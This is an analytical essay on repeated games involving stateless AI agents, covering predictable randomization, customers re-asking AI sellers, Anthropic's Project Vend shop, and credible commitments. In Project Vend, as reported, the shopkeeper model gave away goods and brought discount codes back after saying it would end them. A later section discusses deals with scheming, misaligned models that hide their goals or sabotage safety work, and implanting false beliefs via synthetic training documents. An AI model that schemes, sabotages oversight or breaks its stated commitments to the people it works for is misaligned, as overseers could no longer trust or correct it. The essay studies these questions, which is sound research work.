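To estimate the opponent's gain, Foster used half of the replies to each prompt to choose the opponent's best action, then scored that action against the other half. The gains ranged from 16% to 56% of the opponent's equilibrium payoff. For Haiku, Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, this calculation used only five observations per prompt, and the gains were still between 16% and 26%. Foster did not test whether live opponents would learn to exploit the models this way.

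Missing memory did not cause these failures, since tossing a coin takes no memory. Foster also had the models make ten choices in a row with their earlier choices in view. Asked for a 50–50 mixture, five of the six models switched actions in at least 80% of consecutive decisions, so an opponent could usually predict each choice from the one before. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each action. When Yang and Zhang asked for several answers in one reply, they similarly found that later answers made up for earlier ones. The record improved the overall proportions but did not make the individual choices random.

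The reasoning in the replies suggests a different cause. Many replies calculated the equilibrium mixture correctly but then argued for a single action, and one gave the reason "I have to pick one". Foster's prompt described the game as a one-time decision. That reasoning does little harm in a single meeting with a stranger, but when every instance reasons the same way, the policy becomes predictable.

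Some models randomise better with suitable instructions. According to *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025), stronger models played more randomly when told that uniform random play was the equilibrium, while weaker ones stayed close to deterministic whatever the prompt. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) presents a prompting method that made a model's rock-paper-scissors play random enough to hold off a strong opponent in 100-game matches.

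A more direct remedy is to supply the random number from outside. When Foster gave the models a tool that returned one, their average error in following stated probabilities fell from between 15 and 19 percentage points to 3 or less. In matching pennies, the opponent's estimated gain was no longer distinguishable from zero for Haiku and Luna, but it was still between 4% and 14% for the other four, partly because models did not have to use the tool. Gemma 4 used it in only 7% of decisions when the prizes were unequal. Where the right mixture is known, Foster recommends prescribing it as well as supplying the tool. A firm could go further and have its software draw the action instead of the model.

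### Asking again

Randomness protects a player in matching pennies, but it can hurt a seller whose customers can try again. Suppose an AI seller accepts a certain bad offer in 5% of conversations, independently each time. The chance that a customer gets at least one acceptance in n attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 64% after 20 attempts and 95% after 60. A seller with a memory could recognise a customer who had already made the offer nineteen times, but a stateless seller can't tell the twentieth attempt from the first.

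Because the customer needs only one acceptance, the seller's worst response matters more than its average. Suppose the seller quotes $100 in 95% of conversations and $40 in the rest. The average quote is $97, so a manager who tested the seller on a sample of ordinary customers might see little wrong. But customers who keep asking until the seller quotes $40 will pay $40.

Another conversation has a 5% chance of saving $60, so it is worth $3 to a customer who has so far been offered only $100. The customer should ask again if they value the time and trouble of asking at less than $3. This calculation is the same after any number of refusals, because a refusal doesn't change the odds. When asking takes almost no time or effort, even very rare mistakes become expensive. A customer whose software makes 3,000 attempts has a 95% chance of getting a response that occurs once in a thousand conversations.

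A customer who doesn't know the acceptance rate can also learn from refusals. If the rate were 5%, the chance of sixty refusals in a row would be only about 5%, so after that many the customer has reason to think the rate is lower and may give up.

A hard price floor limits the damage. If the payment software rejects any sale below $80, whatever the model has agreed to, the lucky conversation saves the customer $20 instead of $60, and asking again is worthwhile only if it costs less than $1. The floor works without any memory, but it also blocks sales the firm might want, such as clearing old stock at $70. The firm could instead limit each customer to one quote a day, but its software would have to record who had asked.

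### Pooled records

All instances follow the same policy, so what a counterpart learns from one instance applies to the others. In the matching pennies example, fifty opponents who play five rounds each and pool their records have the same 250 observations as one opponent who plays 250 rounds. Human sales staff differ from one another, so a customer who deals with a soft-hearted clerk learns little about the clerk at the next counter.

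How much pooling records helps depends on why the seller sometimes agrees to the $40 price. If each conversation has an independent 5% chance of getting that price, customers who pool their records learn that asking repeatedly is worthwhile, but each still has to make the attempts. Alternatively, one wording in twenty might always get the $40 price. If each attempt costs $5, a customer who tries wordings at random then spends about $100 on average to find one that works, which is more than the $60 it saves on a single purchase. If a hundred customers share the search, each spends about $1 on average and saves $60.

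The near-deterministic play that Foster found is closer to the second case. Two instances given the same prompt usually chose the same action, but reordering or relabeling the options could change the choice. Foster suggests that experience with one firm's model could help an opponent against other firms that use the same model with similar prompts, and that wider adoption would make such knowledge more valuable. It is still unclear how far this knowledge carries over to different deployments. The supplier in the parts deal might learn a lot from another supplier to the same manufacturer, but less from one that sells to a different firm with its own instructions.

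### Customers and AI sellers

The best-documented case of customers exploiting an AI seller is an experiment by Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Customers talked the model into discounts, and it gave away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. When an employee pointed out that nearly all the customers qualified for its 25% staff discount, the model said it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

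Poor use of memory may have played a part in the return of the discount codes, but the shopkeeper was not stateless. Willison points out in *Project Vend* that it had a tool for keeping notes. Forgetting also doesn't explain why it gave things away in the first place, since a shopkeeper can see that a free tungsten cube loses money without knowing anything about earlier customers.

The second phase comes closer to testing whether better records help. According to Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025), newer Claude models ran the shop with software for tracking customers and orders, and could always see what they had paid for their stock. The business improved, and weeks with a negative profit margin became rare. But Anthropic also changed the models, instructions and other tools, so the improvement can't be credited to the records alone. One of the most effective changes was a rule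 that the shopkeeper check prices and delivery times before quoting, which requires research but no memory of past customers.

Staff still found ways to take advantage. Some tried to buy gold bars below the market price. One convinced the shopkeeper, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted on a name for the shop's AI chief executive and chosen a particular one. The shopkeeper couldn't have checked that claim against customer records unless they included the votes, but it could have asked for proof. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* tested both versions of the set-up in their newsroom and also got free goods. Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to do business like "a friend who just wants to be nice". If so, missing memory was not the main cause. A better memory might let such a seller recognise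 a persistent customer, but the seller would still need to be willing to refuse.

Anthropic added an AI chief executive partly to stop the giveaways, and the results show how a soft price floor can fail. The chief executive told the shopkeeper never to price below a 50% margin. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. But the chief executive ran on the same model as the shopkeeper, and it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, so customers still got some of the same money. A floor in the payment software would have held against persuasion, but it would also have had to count refunds and credits as part of the price to prevent these losses.

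Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that within a year the lunchroom experiment had led to AI-run stores and cafes.

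## Why the record-keeper cannot be held to cooperation

Anthropic's shopkeeper, which staff talked into giving discounts, was too eager to please. In the parts deal, a tougher buyer would not be enough to keep the supplier honest. The supplier ships good parts only if it has a reason to, and a buyer that cannot see the history has no policy that would give it one.

### The argument and its premises

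The main premise is that the model's later actions do not depend on what the record-keeper does now. This follows from the definition of "stateless." For example, April's instance pays in full with the same probability whether the March parts were good or bad.

The argument also assumes that cheating does not lower the record-keeper's later payoffs in any other way. It will have the same choices next week whatever it ships today, and nobody outside the game will punish it. Finally, the argument assumes that the record-keeper wants to maximize its own total payoff and correctly anticipates the model's policy, as players in an equilibrium do.

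Suppose the record-keeper's plan calls in some round for something other than a static best response to what it expects from the model. The record-keeper could play a static best response in that round and then carry on as if it had kept to the plan. It would earn more in that round and the same in every later one, so the plan cannot be optimal. Therefore, in any equilibrium, the record-keeper plays a static best response in every round.

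### The parts deal without memory

Let the buyer pay in full with probability p. A supplier who cheats earns 5 when the buyer pays in full and 1 when it doesn't, which averages

5p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 4p.

If the buyer pays in full with probability p, an honest supplier earns 3 when the buyer pays and 0 when it withholds, an average of 3p. Cheating earns the supplier 1 + p more on average, so it cheats whatever p is. The buyer then earns 0 by paying in full and 1 by withholding, an average of 1 − p, so it does best with p = 0. The only equilibrium outcome is that both sides defect every week.

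The supplier can see the buyer's payments, so it might offer to ship good parts for as long as the buyer pays in full. But whenever it came time to ship them, the supplier would gain by shipping cheap ones. The buyer can secure 1 a week by always withholding, and it has no reason to accept less in return for a promise the supplier won't keep.

Making the supplier more patient doesn't sustain cooperation either. With a discount factor of 0.9, a supplier facing a stateless buyer who always pays in full earns 30 by cooperating and 50 by cheating. If the buyer could play the trigger strategy, cheating would earn only 14. A higher discount factor raises the 30 and the 50 in the same proportion, so cheating always earns more. In equilibrium, each side earns only 10 at a discount factor of 0.9.

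If the prompt includes the date, the buyer can pay in full with a different probability pₜ each week, but the supplier still earns more by cheating (1 + 4pₜ) than by being honest (3pₜ), so it cheats every week. Taking turns fails for the same reason. Suppose the buyer pays in full in odd weeks and withholds in even weeks, when the supplier is supposed to ship good parts. In an even week the supplier gets 0 by being honest and 1 by cheating, and the buyer will pay in full the next week either way. If the supplier always cheats, it averages 3 and the buyer averages 0.5, which is less than the buyer could get by never paying in full. A shared coin doesn't help either, because the supplier's deliveries don't affect how it lands.

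Unlike the collapse of cooperation between two players who remember everything, none of this depends on a known last round.

### Undetectable deviations

The supplier's cheating is an undetectable deviation, a notion that the game theorist Ehud Lehrer introduced in *Lower equilibrium payoffs in two-player repeated games with non-observable actions* (1989). Renault and Tomala's *Communication equilibrium payoffs in repeated games with imperfect monitoring* (2004) defines it by two conditions. The deviation must leave every other player's signals unchanged, whatever those players do, and it must give the deviator at least as much information as the prescribed action would have.

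The condition about information is there because other players can ask questions. Suppose a buyer with a good memory sends back a crate of faulty parts each month for the supplier to inspect. If the supplier throws the crate away unopened, the buyer sees no difference. But the buyer packed the crate, so it can ask what was inside, and a supplier who never looked can't reliably answer.

In symbols, let fⱼ(a, c) be the signal that player j receives when player i chooses a and the others choose c. Action b is an undetectable replacement for a if

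fⱼ(b, c) = fⱼ(a, c) for every other player j and every c,

and if b lets player i distinguish any two choices by the others that a would have let it distinguish. In equilibrium, such a replacement must not pay. If it did, player i would make it every time and nobody could respond.

A stateless buyer starts the next round with no record of what the supplier shipped, so the condition on signals holds for any pair of the supplier's actions. The supplier sees the payment whether it shipped good parts or cheap ones, so the condition on information also holds. Each of its actions is therefore an undetectable replacement for the other, and the supplier must choose the one that earns more in the current round.

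Renault and Tomala report a result for two players who care only about their long-run average payoffs, which amounts to unlimited patience, and who can communicate through a mediator. The equilibrium payoffs are those that give each player at least its security value and can arise without leaving anyone a profitable deviation that would go undetected. In the parts deal, only a payoff of 1 for each side meets both conditions. The result assumes that players remember their own actions, so the buyer would do no better if it remembered every payment it had made but nothing about the deliveries.

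Knowing its own past payoffs would help it much more. Lehrer's *Two-Player Repeated Games with Nonobservable Actions and Observable Payoffs* studies players who can't see each other's actions but learn their own payoffs. The buyer's four possible payoffs (3, 0, 5 and 1) are all different, so the buyer could work out from its payoff what the supplier had shipped.

### The Sugaya–Wolitzky bound

Lehrer's conditions separate deviations that others can detect from those they can't. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, prove the square-root bound on the gain from deviating, which also takes account of how detectable a deviation is. As a formula, it is

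g ≤ √( δ/(1 − δ) · χ² · V ).

Here g is what a player would gain per round from a given deviation, such as defecting whenever the plan says to cooperate, if later play didn't change. V is the variance of the player's payoffs. The bound evaluates g, χ² and V at the mix of actions that the equilibrium produces over the whole game, with later rounds counting for less. The detectability χ² compares the probability of each signal y under the prescribed actions a with its probability under the actions a′ that result from the deviation:

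χ² = Σ p(y | a) · [ (p(y | a) − p(y | a′)) / p(y | a) ]².

If the prescribed actions vary, χ² is the average over them.

The theorem assumes finite numbers of players, actions and signals, and a discount factor below 1. It also assumes that every signal that can occur has some chance of occurring whatever the players do. This rules out a supplier who sees every payment perfectly, but a supplier who misread one payment in a million would satisfy the assumption. The direct argument for the parts deal doesn't need it. The bound holds in every Nash equilibrium, whether the signals are public or private. The proof requires only that the player in question is making a best reply, so it covers the supplier even though the buyer is limited to stationary strategies.

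If the buyer is stateless, the supplier's deliveries don't change the probability of any signal. Every term in the sum is then zero, so χ² is zero and g cannot be positive. To see why no punishment can get round this, let w(y) be the supplier's expected future payoff after signal y. By cheating, the supplier loses

Σ [p(y | a) − p(y | a′)] · w(y)

in expected future payoffs. A harsher punishment changes w(y), but the terms in brackets are all zero.

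Even weak detection may allow frequent honesty if the players are patient. Suppose the buyer remembers the results of a weekly inspection that is right only 51% of the time. The detectability of cheating, in a round when the supplier should be honest, is 0.02²/(0.51 × 0.49), or about 0.0016. Cheating gains the supplier at least 1 each time, and the variance of its payoffs cannot exceed 6.25 because they all lie between 0 and 5. With δ at 0.9, the bound implies that the supplier can be honest in at most about 9% of rounds, weighted by discounting. With δ at 0.99, the limit rises to about 99%. The bound does not guarantee that an equilibrium reaches these limits.

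Signals also need to affect what the victim does. Wolitzky illustrates this with a two-period game in which the players first face a prisoner's dilemma and then choose between a good and a bad way to coordinate. After the first period, each player gets a private, slightly noisy signal of what the other did. They might plan to cooperate and then choose the good option unless they saw a defection. But if the errors in the two signals are independent, a player who sees a defection will attribute it to noise, because in equilibrium the other player was sure to cooperate. The other player probably saw cooperation and will choose the good option, so the best response is to choose it too. Since nobody acts on a bad signal, defecting in the first period goes unpunished.

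Wolitzky's proof covers equilibria in which each player's choice is strictly better than the alternatives. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) likewise finds that when private signals are independent, players choose the stage-game equilibrium in every round in a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma. Some other equilibria support cooperation, for instance by keeping players indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so that they are willing to react to signals from which they learn nothing new. Wolitzky calls the realism of such strategies debatable.

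### Record-keepers who cooperate anyway

Real suppliers often behave better than the one in the argument, because one or other of its premises doesn't hold for them.

The supplier may care about the buyer. When the buyer pays in full, honest delivery costs the supplier 2 and gives the buyer 3 more. A supplier who values each point of the buyer's payoff at two thirds of a point of its own, or more, will therefore ship good parts. It still plays a static best response, but to payoffs that include its concern for the buyer. (The buyer then becomes the only side with a temptation to cheat.)

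A contract can have the same effect on a selfish supplier. Cheating a buyer who always pays in full gains the supplier 2 a week, so the expected penalty must be at least 2. If an auditor catches one bad delivery in four, the penalty must be at least 8. The buyer's instances don't need to remember anything, but someone must inspect the parts and keep evidence that a court will accept.

Third parties, such as a purchasing manager who checks the files or other customers who read a bad review, can also supply the missing memory. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's bound, detectability depends on the signals that all the players receive, so a deviation that its victim cannot see can still be detectable. But a third party matters only if it is able and willing to affect the supplier's payoff, so a reviewer whom nobody reads gives the supplier no reason to be honest.

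Finally, the supplier may not know that the purchasing agent is stateless. If it thinks the agent might have records, it has some reason to cooperate. A consumer who has just switched off a chatbot's memory knows that the chatbot can't see their past conversations, so they don't have this reason.

### Good conduct that the model never sees

An honest supplier also loses from the buyer's lack of memory. Suppose a buyer with memory withholds part of the payment until it has received ten good deliveries, then pays in full as long as the parts stay good. The supplier gets 0 a week for the first ten weeks and 3 a week afterwards, whereas it could get 1 a week by cheating. With δ at 0.9, it gives up about 6.5 over the ten weeks for later gains worth about 7, so earning the buyer's trust is barely worthwhile.

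With a stateless buyer, the supplier bears the same cost and gets nothing in return. The buyer's eleventh instance has no information about the ten good deliveries, so it treats this supplier exactly as it would treat one that had cheated ten times. A supplier that could commit to cooperating if the buyer did would gain up to 2 a week from a record the buyer could trust.

### Promises that developers make to models

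An AI company has the same difficulty when it wants one of its models to trust it. The company can keep records of what it promised an instance and whether it kept its word, but the instance's knowledge normally ends with the conversation.

Writing on this problem since 2025 has mostly concerned misaligned models, whose goals differ from those their developers intended. *Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes compensating such models for revealing their misalignment, ceasing to sabotage safety work or helping to make later models safe. An early schemer is a misaligned model that strategically hides its aims but is too weak to have a good chance of taking over. Redwood identifies credible commitment as the main obstacle to such deals. It also points out that negotiating is riskier for the model than for humans, because humans may learn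 something from the conversation while the model by default forgets it.

Payment may also come years later. Nardo's *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* describes deals in which models promise to be safe and useful for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028, and humans compensate them afterwards if they complied. The instance that agreed to the deal would normally have ended long before then.

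Suppose a disclosure is worth 10 to the developer and costs the model 2, by the model's own standards, and the developer promises to pay 4 for it. If the developer pays, it gains 6 and the model gains 2. Once the developer has the disclosure, though, it can keep all 10 by not paying, and if no later instance finds out, it loses no future deals. A model that puts the chance of payment below one half should refuse, even if this developer means to pay.

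The developer can offer more to make up for the doubt, as Redwood Research suggests, although it warns that offers that are too high may be hard to believe. If the model puts the chance of payment at one quarter, the developer must promise at least 8. If the model puts it below one fifth, the developer would have to promise more than the disclosure is worth, so no deal is possible.

#### Paying at once or through others

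An immediate payment avoids the problem of memory, because the same instance can make the disclosure and receive the payment. The forum post *a taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned ais* favours quick, irreversible payments that the model can verify. Such payments suit purchases the developer can also check at once, like evidence of misalignment. A promise not to attempt a takeover later is harder to buy this way, because the developer would have to pay before knowing whether the model would comply.

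Even an immediate payment can be worth little if the model can't keep it. In the post's example, a developer wires money to a bank account and gives the model the login details. Unless the model spends the money straight away, people may take it back, because a model has no legal personhood and cannot enforce a right to property. Redwood Research therefore suggests a foundation whose trustees would hold money for a model and represent its interests. The model would then rely less on the company and mainly on the foundation, a third party with a memory and a duty to act. Redwood Research concedes, however, that it may be hard to bind the trustees legally.

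A developer might also pay because it thinks it ought to. Redwood Research expects promises to become more credible as concern for AI welfare becomes mainstream. As with the kind supplier, payment then depends on how much the record-keeper cares. A company under pressure from competitors might care less when the payment falls due than when it made the promise.

#### Records in the training data

Developers can also let later models learn how they treated earlier ones. In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden proposes that companies publicly commit to honesty in certain dealings with models. People would discuss the commitments online, and later models would train on those discussions. A company that broke a promise could then lose future deals, even though the instance it cheated had ended.

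*the hidden cost of our lies to ai* argues that something like this has already happened. After the chatbot Sydney's conversation with the journalist Kevin Roose, a language model produced a rant ending "I hate Kevin Roose". The essay also argues that later models learned from Sydney's fate to be guarded about inner experiences. These examples are some evidence that published events can affect how later models behave, but companies also changed their training policies after the incident. Neither example shows a model deciding whether to trust a promise.

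Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns Finnveden's idea into company rules. The company would reserve a pair of tags for statements it guarantees to be true, filter those tags out of users' messages and log every authorised use. A compliance officer would report each quarter on whether staff had followed the rules. Where practical, the company would put the logs and internal discussions into its training data, and it would not remove examples of violations. The draft makes exceptions for false statements in pre-training data and for some adversarial tests. The company would train models used in those tests not to rely on the tags.

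The developer selects the training data, so it could train a model on invented accounts of promises it had kept, just as a supplier who wrote the buyer's delivery records could make itself look honest. Forethought, a research organisation, thinks it plausible that advanced models will be able to tell real discussions from synthetic ones. The taxonomy post is less sure that this will happen by default. It describes a method that implants plausible false beliefs reasonably well by training on tens of thousands of synthetic documents, and it judges that current models have no channel of information secure against their developers. It suggests halting some research into such methods. As long as faking a record is easier than keeping the promise, a record of kept promises is weak evidence for the model.

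The record so far is mixed. Finnveden objects to an experiment in a paper on "sleeper agents", models with hidden behaviour, because it resembled an offer of a deal and the researchers did not follow through even when the model confessed. He prefers a later experiment by Ryan Greenblatt, who offered Claude a deal to reveal its objections to its training and kept the main commitments. But the prompt in that experiment also contained false statements about how Anthropic trained its models. Anthropic's model welfare lead explained the full situation when Claude asked for more information.

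#### Promises that a model can predict

A model with no record of a developer's conduct might still judge whether an offer is genuine. Redwood Research argues that if models are good at this, developers have a reason to make real commitments. In the disclosure example, suppose the model correctly predicts with probability q whether the developer will pay, and discloses only if it expects payment. A developer who will pay earns 6q on average and one who won't earns 10(1 − q), so the developer who will pay does better when q is above 5/8.

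This doesn't contradict the equilibrium argument, which assumes that the model's action is independent of what the record-keeper is about to do. If the model is a good predictor, that assumption fails. But the developer still gains by not paying once it has the disclosure, so it will pay only if it bound itself beforehand or is unwilling to break its word. The model also has to predict this from information that the developer may control.

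## Punishing a player that cannot see the punishment

The supplier in the parts deal cheats because nothing stops it. Suppose it now commits to the trigger strategy by building it into order software that nobody at the firm can override. The software ships good parts until the buyer withholds part of a payment, and cheap parts every week after that. The manufacturer knows this when it writes the instructions for its stateless purchasing agent.

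No instance of the agent can detect that the punishment has begun, because instances receive the same text in punished weeks as in other weeks. The threat can still change the agent's behaviour, because it changes which policy the manufacturer should choose.

### What each policy is worth

With a discount factor of 0.9, the two simplest policies are always paying in full, which is worth 30 (3 every week), and never doing so, which is worth 14 (5 once, then 1 a week). Both are worth the same to a player with memory who faces the trigger strategy. The manufacturer should therefore have its agent always pay in full. Even a buyer with a perfect memory couldn't get more than 30 from this supplier, so forgetting doesn't lower the manufacturer's payoff as long as the agent never fails to pay in full.

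Now let the agent pay in full 90% of the time, at random, and call the value of this policy V. While the supplier is still cooperating, the agent averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 5 = 3.2 a week. After the first lapse the supplier ships cheap parts for good. The agent, unaware of this, still pays in full nine weeks in ten, so it averages only 0.1 a week, worth 1 in total. Each week there is a 90% chance that the supplier is still cooperating the week after, so

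V = 3.2 + 0.9 × (0.9V + 0.1 × 1) = 3.29 + 0.81V,

which gives V = 3.29/0.19, or about 17.3.

A lapse in one week out of ten thus reduces the value by over 40%. The first lapse comes in the tenth week on average. It gains the agent 2 once, but permanently ends the good deliveries. A buyer that remembered its lapse would stop paying in full afterwards and get 1 a week. With the same 10% weekly chance of a first lapse, its position would be worth about 21.6. So of the 12.7 that the agent loses, 8.4 comes from the punishment and 4.3 from paying in full for cheap parts during the punishment.

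| Chance of paying in full each week | Value to the buyer |
|---|---|
| 100% | 30 |
| 99% | 27.7 |
| 90% | 17.3 |
| 80% | 13.4 |
| 50% | 11.4 |
| 0% | 14 |

Below about 82%, the agent does worse than if it never paid in full, because it provokes the punishment and then keeps cooperating during it. Randomness protected the model in matching pennies, but here the manufacturer should minimize it, for example by having ordinary software release the payment.

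People also respond to punishment they can't yet see. In *Unobserved punishment supports cooperation* (Fudenberg and Pathak, 2010), 132 students decided how much of 20 tokens to contribute to a common project, in groups of four that changed every round. After contributing, each student could pay 1 token to take 3 from another member. Some students learned after each round how much they had lost this way, and others learned only after ten rounds. The students who had to wait contributed 60–65% of their tokens, compared with 35–45% for the rest. But two sessions held on the same day, one of each kind, had similar contributions, so it is safer to conclude only that hiding the punishment did not reduce cooperation. The students knew the rules and could guess that others would punish low contributions, much as the manufacturer knows about the trigger.

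The threat has to be serious, though. In *Cooperation and Punishment under Uncertain Enforcement*, Sousa (2010) studied a similar game in which punishment often failed to take effect. Sousa found that punishment did not promote cooperation when enforcement was unlikely and people seldom punished free riders. This is a concern for a supplier who relies on a threat that the manufacturer has only read about.

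### Errors in the record

So far the supplier's record has been accurate. Suppose instead that the software logs a full payment as a short one 5% of the time, perhaps because a bank fee reduced the amount that arrived. An agent that always pays in full gets 3 this week and has a 95% chance of starting the next week in the same position. Otherwise it gets 0 from then on. The value of the policy is therefore

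V = 3 + 0.9 × 0.95V = 3/0.145,

or about 20.7. A buyer that notices the punishment as soon as it starts can withhold payment from then on and get 1 a week, worth 10. Its position is worth

V = 3 + 0.9 × (0.95V + 0.05 × 10) = 3.45/0.145,

or about 23.8. (If it notices one week late, the figure is 23.5.) Both buyers lose about 6 because the record is unreliable, and the stateless one loses another 3 because it can't react.

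Always withholding is still worth 14, because those errors affect only rounds in which the buyer cooperated. If the error rate is ε, always paying in full is worth 3/(0.1 + 0.9ε) to the stateless buyer, which falls below 14 once ε exceeds about 13%. It is worth (3 + 9ε)/(0.1 + 0.9ε) to the buyer with memory, which stays above 14 until ε reaches about 44%. At error rates between these two thresholds, the supplier can therefore get cooperation only from a buyer who sees the punishment.

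Even a small error rate eventually ends cooperation. At 5%, the supplier has about a 93% chance of starting to punish a blameless agent within a year. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* also finds that mistakes inevitably push the trigger strategy into permanent defection.

Knowing the date helps a little. By week 19, the chance that the supplier is still cooperating has fallen to about 40%, and the best plan of the form "pay until a certain week, then stop" stops paying then. That plan is worth 21.2 instead of 20.7. The manufacturer gains this half point by having its agent retaliate in a fixed week, whether or not the supplier has stopped cooperating.

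### Lenience, apologies and amends

The agent can't protect itself, so any protection has to come from the supplier's rule. People become more patient when mistakes are possible. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had students play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which a computer reversed one move in eight. In the versions where cooperation could be an equilibrium, players cooperated in 63–77% of the rounds right after their partner's first defection, compared with 13–42% in games without errors. The successful strategies did not punish the first defection, and many also tried to return to cooperation after punishing.

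Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019), in *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity*, study a tolerant version of the trigger that starts punishing only after K recorded defections. Their records contain the same kind of error as the supplier's. If the supplier waits for a second bad entry, always paying in full is worth 27.1 to the stateless buyer instead of 20.7. A higher K protects honest buyers for longer, but Clark and colleagues point out that it also lets a player with a clean record defect safely for a while. With K at 3, a buyer whose instructions include the date would get 29.4 by withholding payment in week 1 and paying in full from week 2, compared with 29.1 by always paying. Without the date, the buyer has no way to defect once and then stop.

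A supplier could also punish for one week at a time. If it plays tit-for-tat on the same faulty record, always paying in full is worth about 28.7, because the supplier goes back to good parts as soon as it logs a full payment. The agent's blindness helps here. Two tit-for-tat players can retaliate back and forth over a single mistake for a long time, but an agent that never sees the retaliation never answers it. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that "contrite" tit-for-tat restores cooperation especially quickly once other players have adapted to errors. A contrite player accepts punishment for its own mistakes without retaliating, so it has to know when it has made one. An agent that always cooperates gets the same effect without that knowledge.

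By contrast, an agent facing the strict trigger would need to persuade the supplier to cooperate again, and it doesn't know that there is anything to discuss. *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* (Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues, 2015) reports simulations in which agreements can survive frequent mistakes if apologies are costly enough to be sincere. Language models can make such apologies when they know what happened. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) told pairs of instances of the same model how a round had ended, let them apologise and offer compensation, and then asked for their next moves. After one side had defected, compensated apologies from GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro led to mutual cooperation, but those from Claude Opus 4.8 and Mistral Large 3 did not. Mistral's model sometimes apologised after being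 exploited and then kept defecting.

Even in the version that Ufeoshi and colleagues call "no-memory", the models knew the outcome of the round they were apologising for. A stateless agent would have to rely on the supplier's account of what happened. If it compensated every supplier who complained of a short payment, a dishonest supplier would complain every week.

### What a single instance should do

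The calculations so far compare whole policies, but each instance acts only once. Take an undated instance that cares about the manufacturer's later weeks as well as its own, and expects every other instance to pay in full. The value of its choice depends on whether the punishment has begun:

| | Punishment not begun | Punishment begun |
|---|---|---|
| **Pay in full** | 30 | 0 |
| **Withhold** | 5 | 1 |

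The 5 comes from a single good week, after which the other instances keep paying in full for cheap parts and gain nothing. If the instance thinks there is a probability q that the punishment has not begun, paying is worth 30q and withholding is worth 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q. Paying is at least as good when q is at least 1/26, or about 4%. The instance should pay even if it is fairly sure that the supplier is already punishing it, because paying after the punishment has begun loses only 1, while withholding before it has begun loses 25.

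With a 5% error rate, the 30 in the table falls to 20.7, and the required probability rises to about 6%. For an instance that does not know the date, the probability will normally be well above this. If the discount factor is the chance that the deal continues for another week, about 69% of all weeks come before the punishment. For an instance that knows the date, the probability would fall below 6% in week 56. Under the manufacturer's best plan, payments stop much earlier, in week 19, because a change of policy saves the loss in every week that follows, while a single instance expects later instances to keep paying whatever it does, so withholding saves it only one week's loss.

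The instance can also end up withholding because it expects all the others to withhold. Under that expectation, if the punishment has not begun, paying is worth 3 + 0.9 × 14 = 15.6 and withholding 14. If it has begun, paying is worth 9 and withholding 10. The instance should now pay only if q is at least 5/13, or about 38%. But when everyone else withholds, only the first week escapes punishment, which on average is one week in ten. The instance therefore has no reason to depart from the policy of withholding, although that policy is worth less than half as much as always paying.

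An instance that cares only about its own week should withhold regardless of the threat, because withholding is its static best response. The manufacturer would therefore have to take the decision away from it.

The threat also fails if neither the instance nor the manufacturer knows about it. Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, had a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters play 30-round prisoner's dilemmas against opponents whose strategies it had to guess from the last ten rounds. When it couldn't identify the strategy, it tended to defect. This did no harm against an opponent that moved at random, but an opponent playing the trigger strategy retaliated permanently. The history was of limited help, because an unbroken run of cooperation looks the same whether the opponent would punish a defection or ignore it. A stateless instance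 sees no history at all, so someone has to put the supplier's rule into its prompt.

### Whether the threat is credible

A manufacturer has no reason to doubt that the supplier would ship cheap parts after a short payment, since the supplier would like to ship them anyway. The manufacturer needs proof of the other half of the rule, the promise to ship good parts until then. A supplier that was free to break this promise would do so in the first week, to earn 50 instead of 30. So the software must be impossible to override, and the manufacturer must have some evidence that it is.

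The manufacturer doesn't need conclusive evidence that the supplier is bound. Suppose it gives probability r to the supplier being bound and expects an unbound supplier to cheat every week. Always paying is worth 30r and never paying is worth 14r + 10(1 − r), so paying is better if r is above 5/13, again about 38%. With a 5% error rate in the record, the threshold rises to 60%.

Errors also benefit the supplier. Once a false entry triggers the punishment, the supplier ships cheap parts while the agent keeps paying in full, so the supplier gets 5 a week instead of 3. With 5% errors, the deal is worth about 36.2 to the supplier, up from 30. A supplier who could slip a false entry into the log in the first week would get 48, even though its software still followed the trigger strategy exactly. Binding the response is therefore not enough if the supplier still controls the record. It would be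 safer for the software to read payments from the manufacturer's bank, which gains nothing from a false entry.

Reputation can sometimes replace the commitment. Clark and colleagues analyse players who keep meeting strangers and see only how often each stranger has defected. Their tolerant trigger strategy can sustain cooperation, but only if a player gains substantially more by defecting against a defector than against a cooperator. In the parts deal, defecting gains a player 1 against a defector and 2 against a cooperator. Clark and colleagues show that with such payoffs, records of this kind cannot robustly support cooperation, even between players who can all read them.

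### People against a trigger-playing robot

Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, tested how well people handle a committed trigger strategy when they know exactly what it is. They explained a computer's rule to participants, quizzed them on it, and then had them play 24 repeated prisoner's dilemmas against the computer. Mutual cooperation earned each player 75 points and mutual defection 30, while a lone defector got 120 and the cooperator 15. Each game had a known chance δ of continuing after every round. With these payoffs, cooperation is better when δ is above one half, as in the parts deal.

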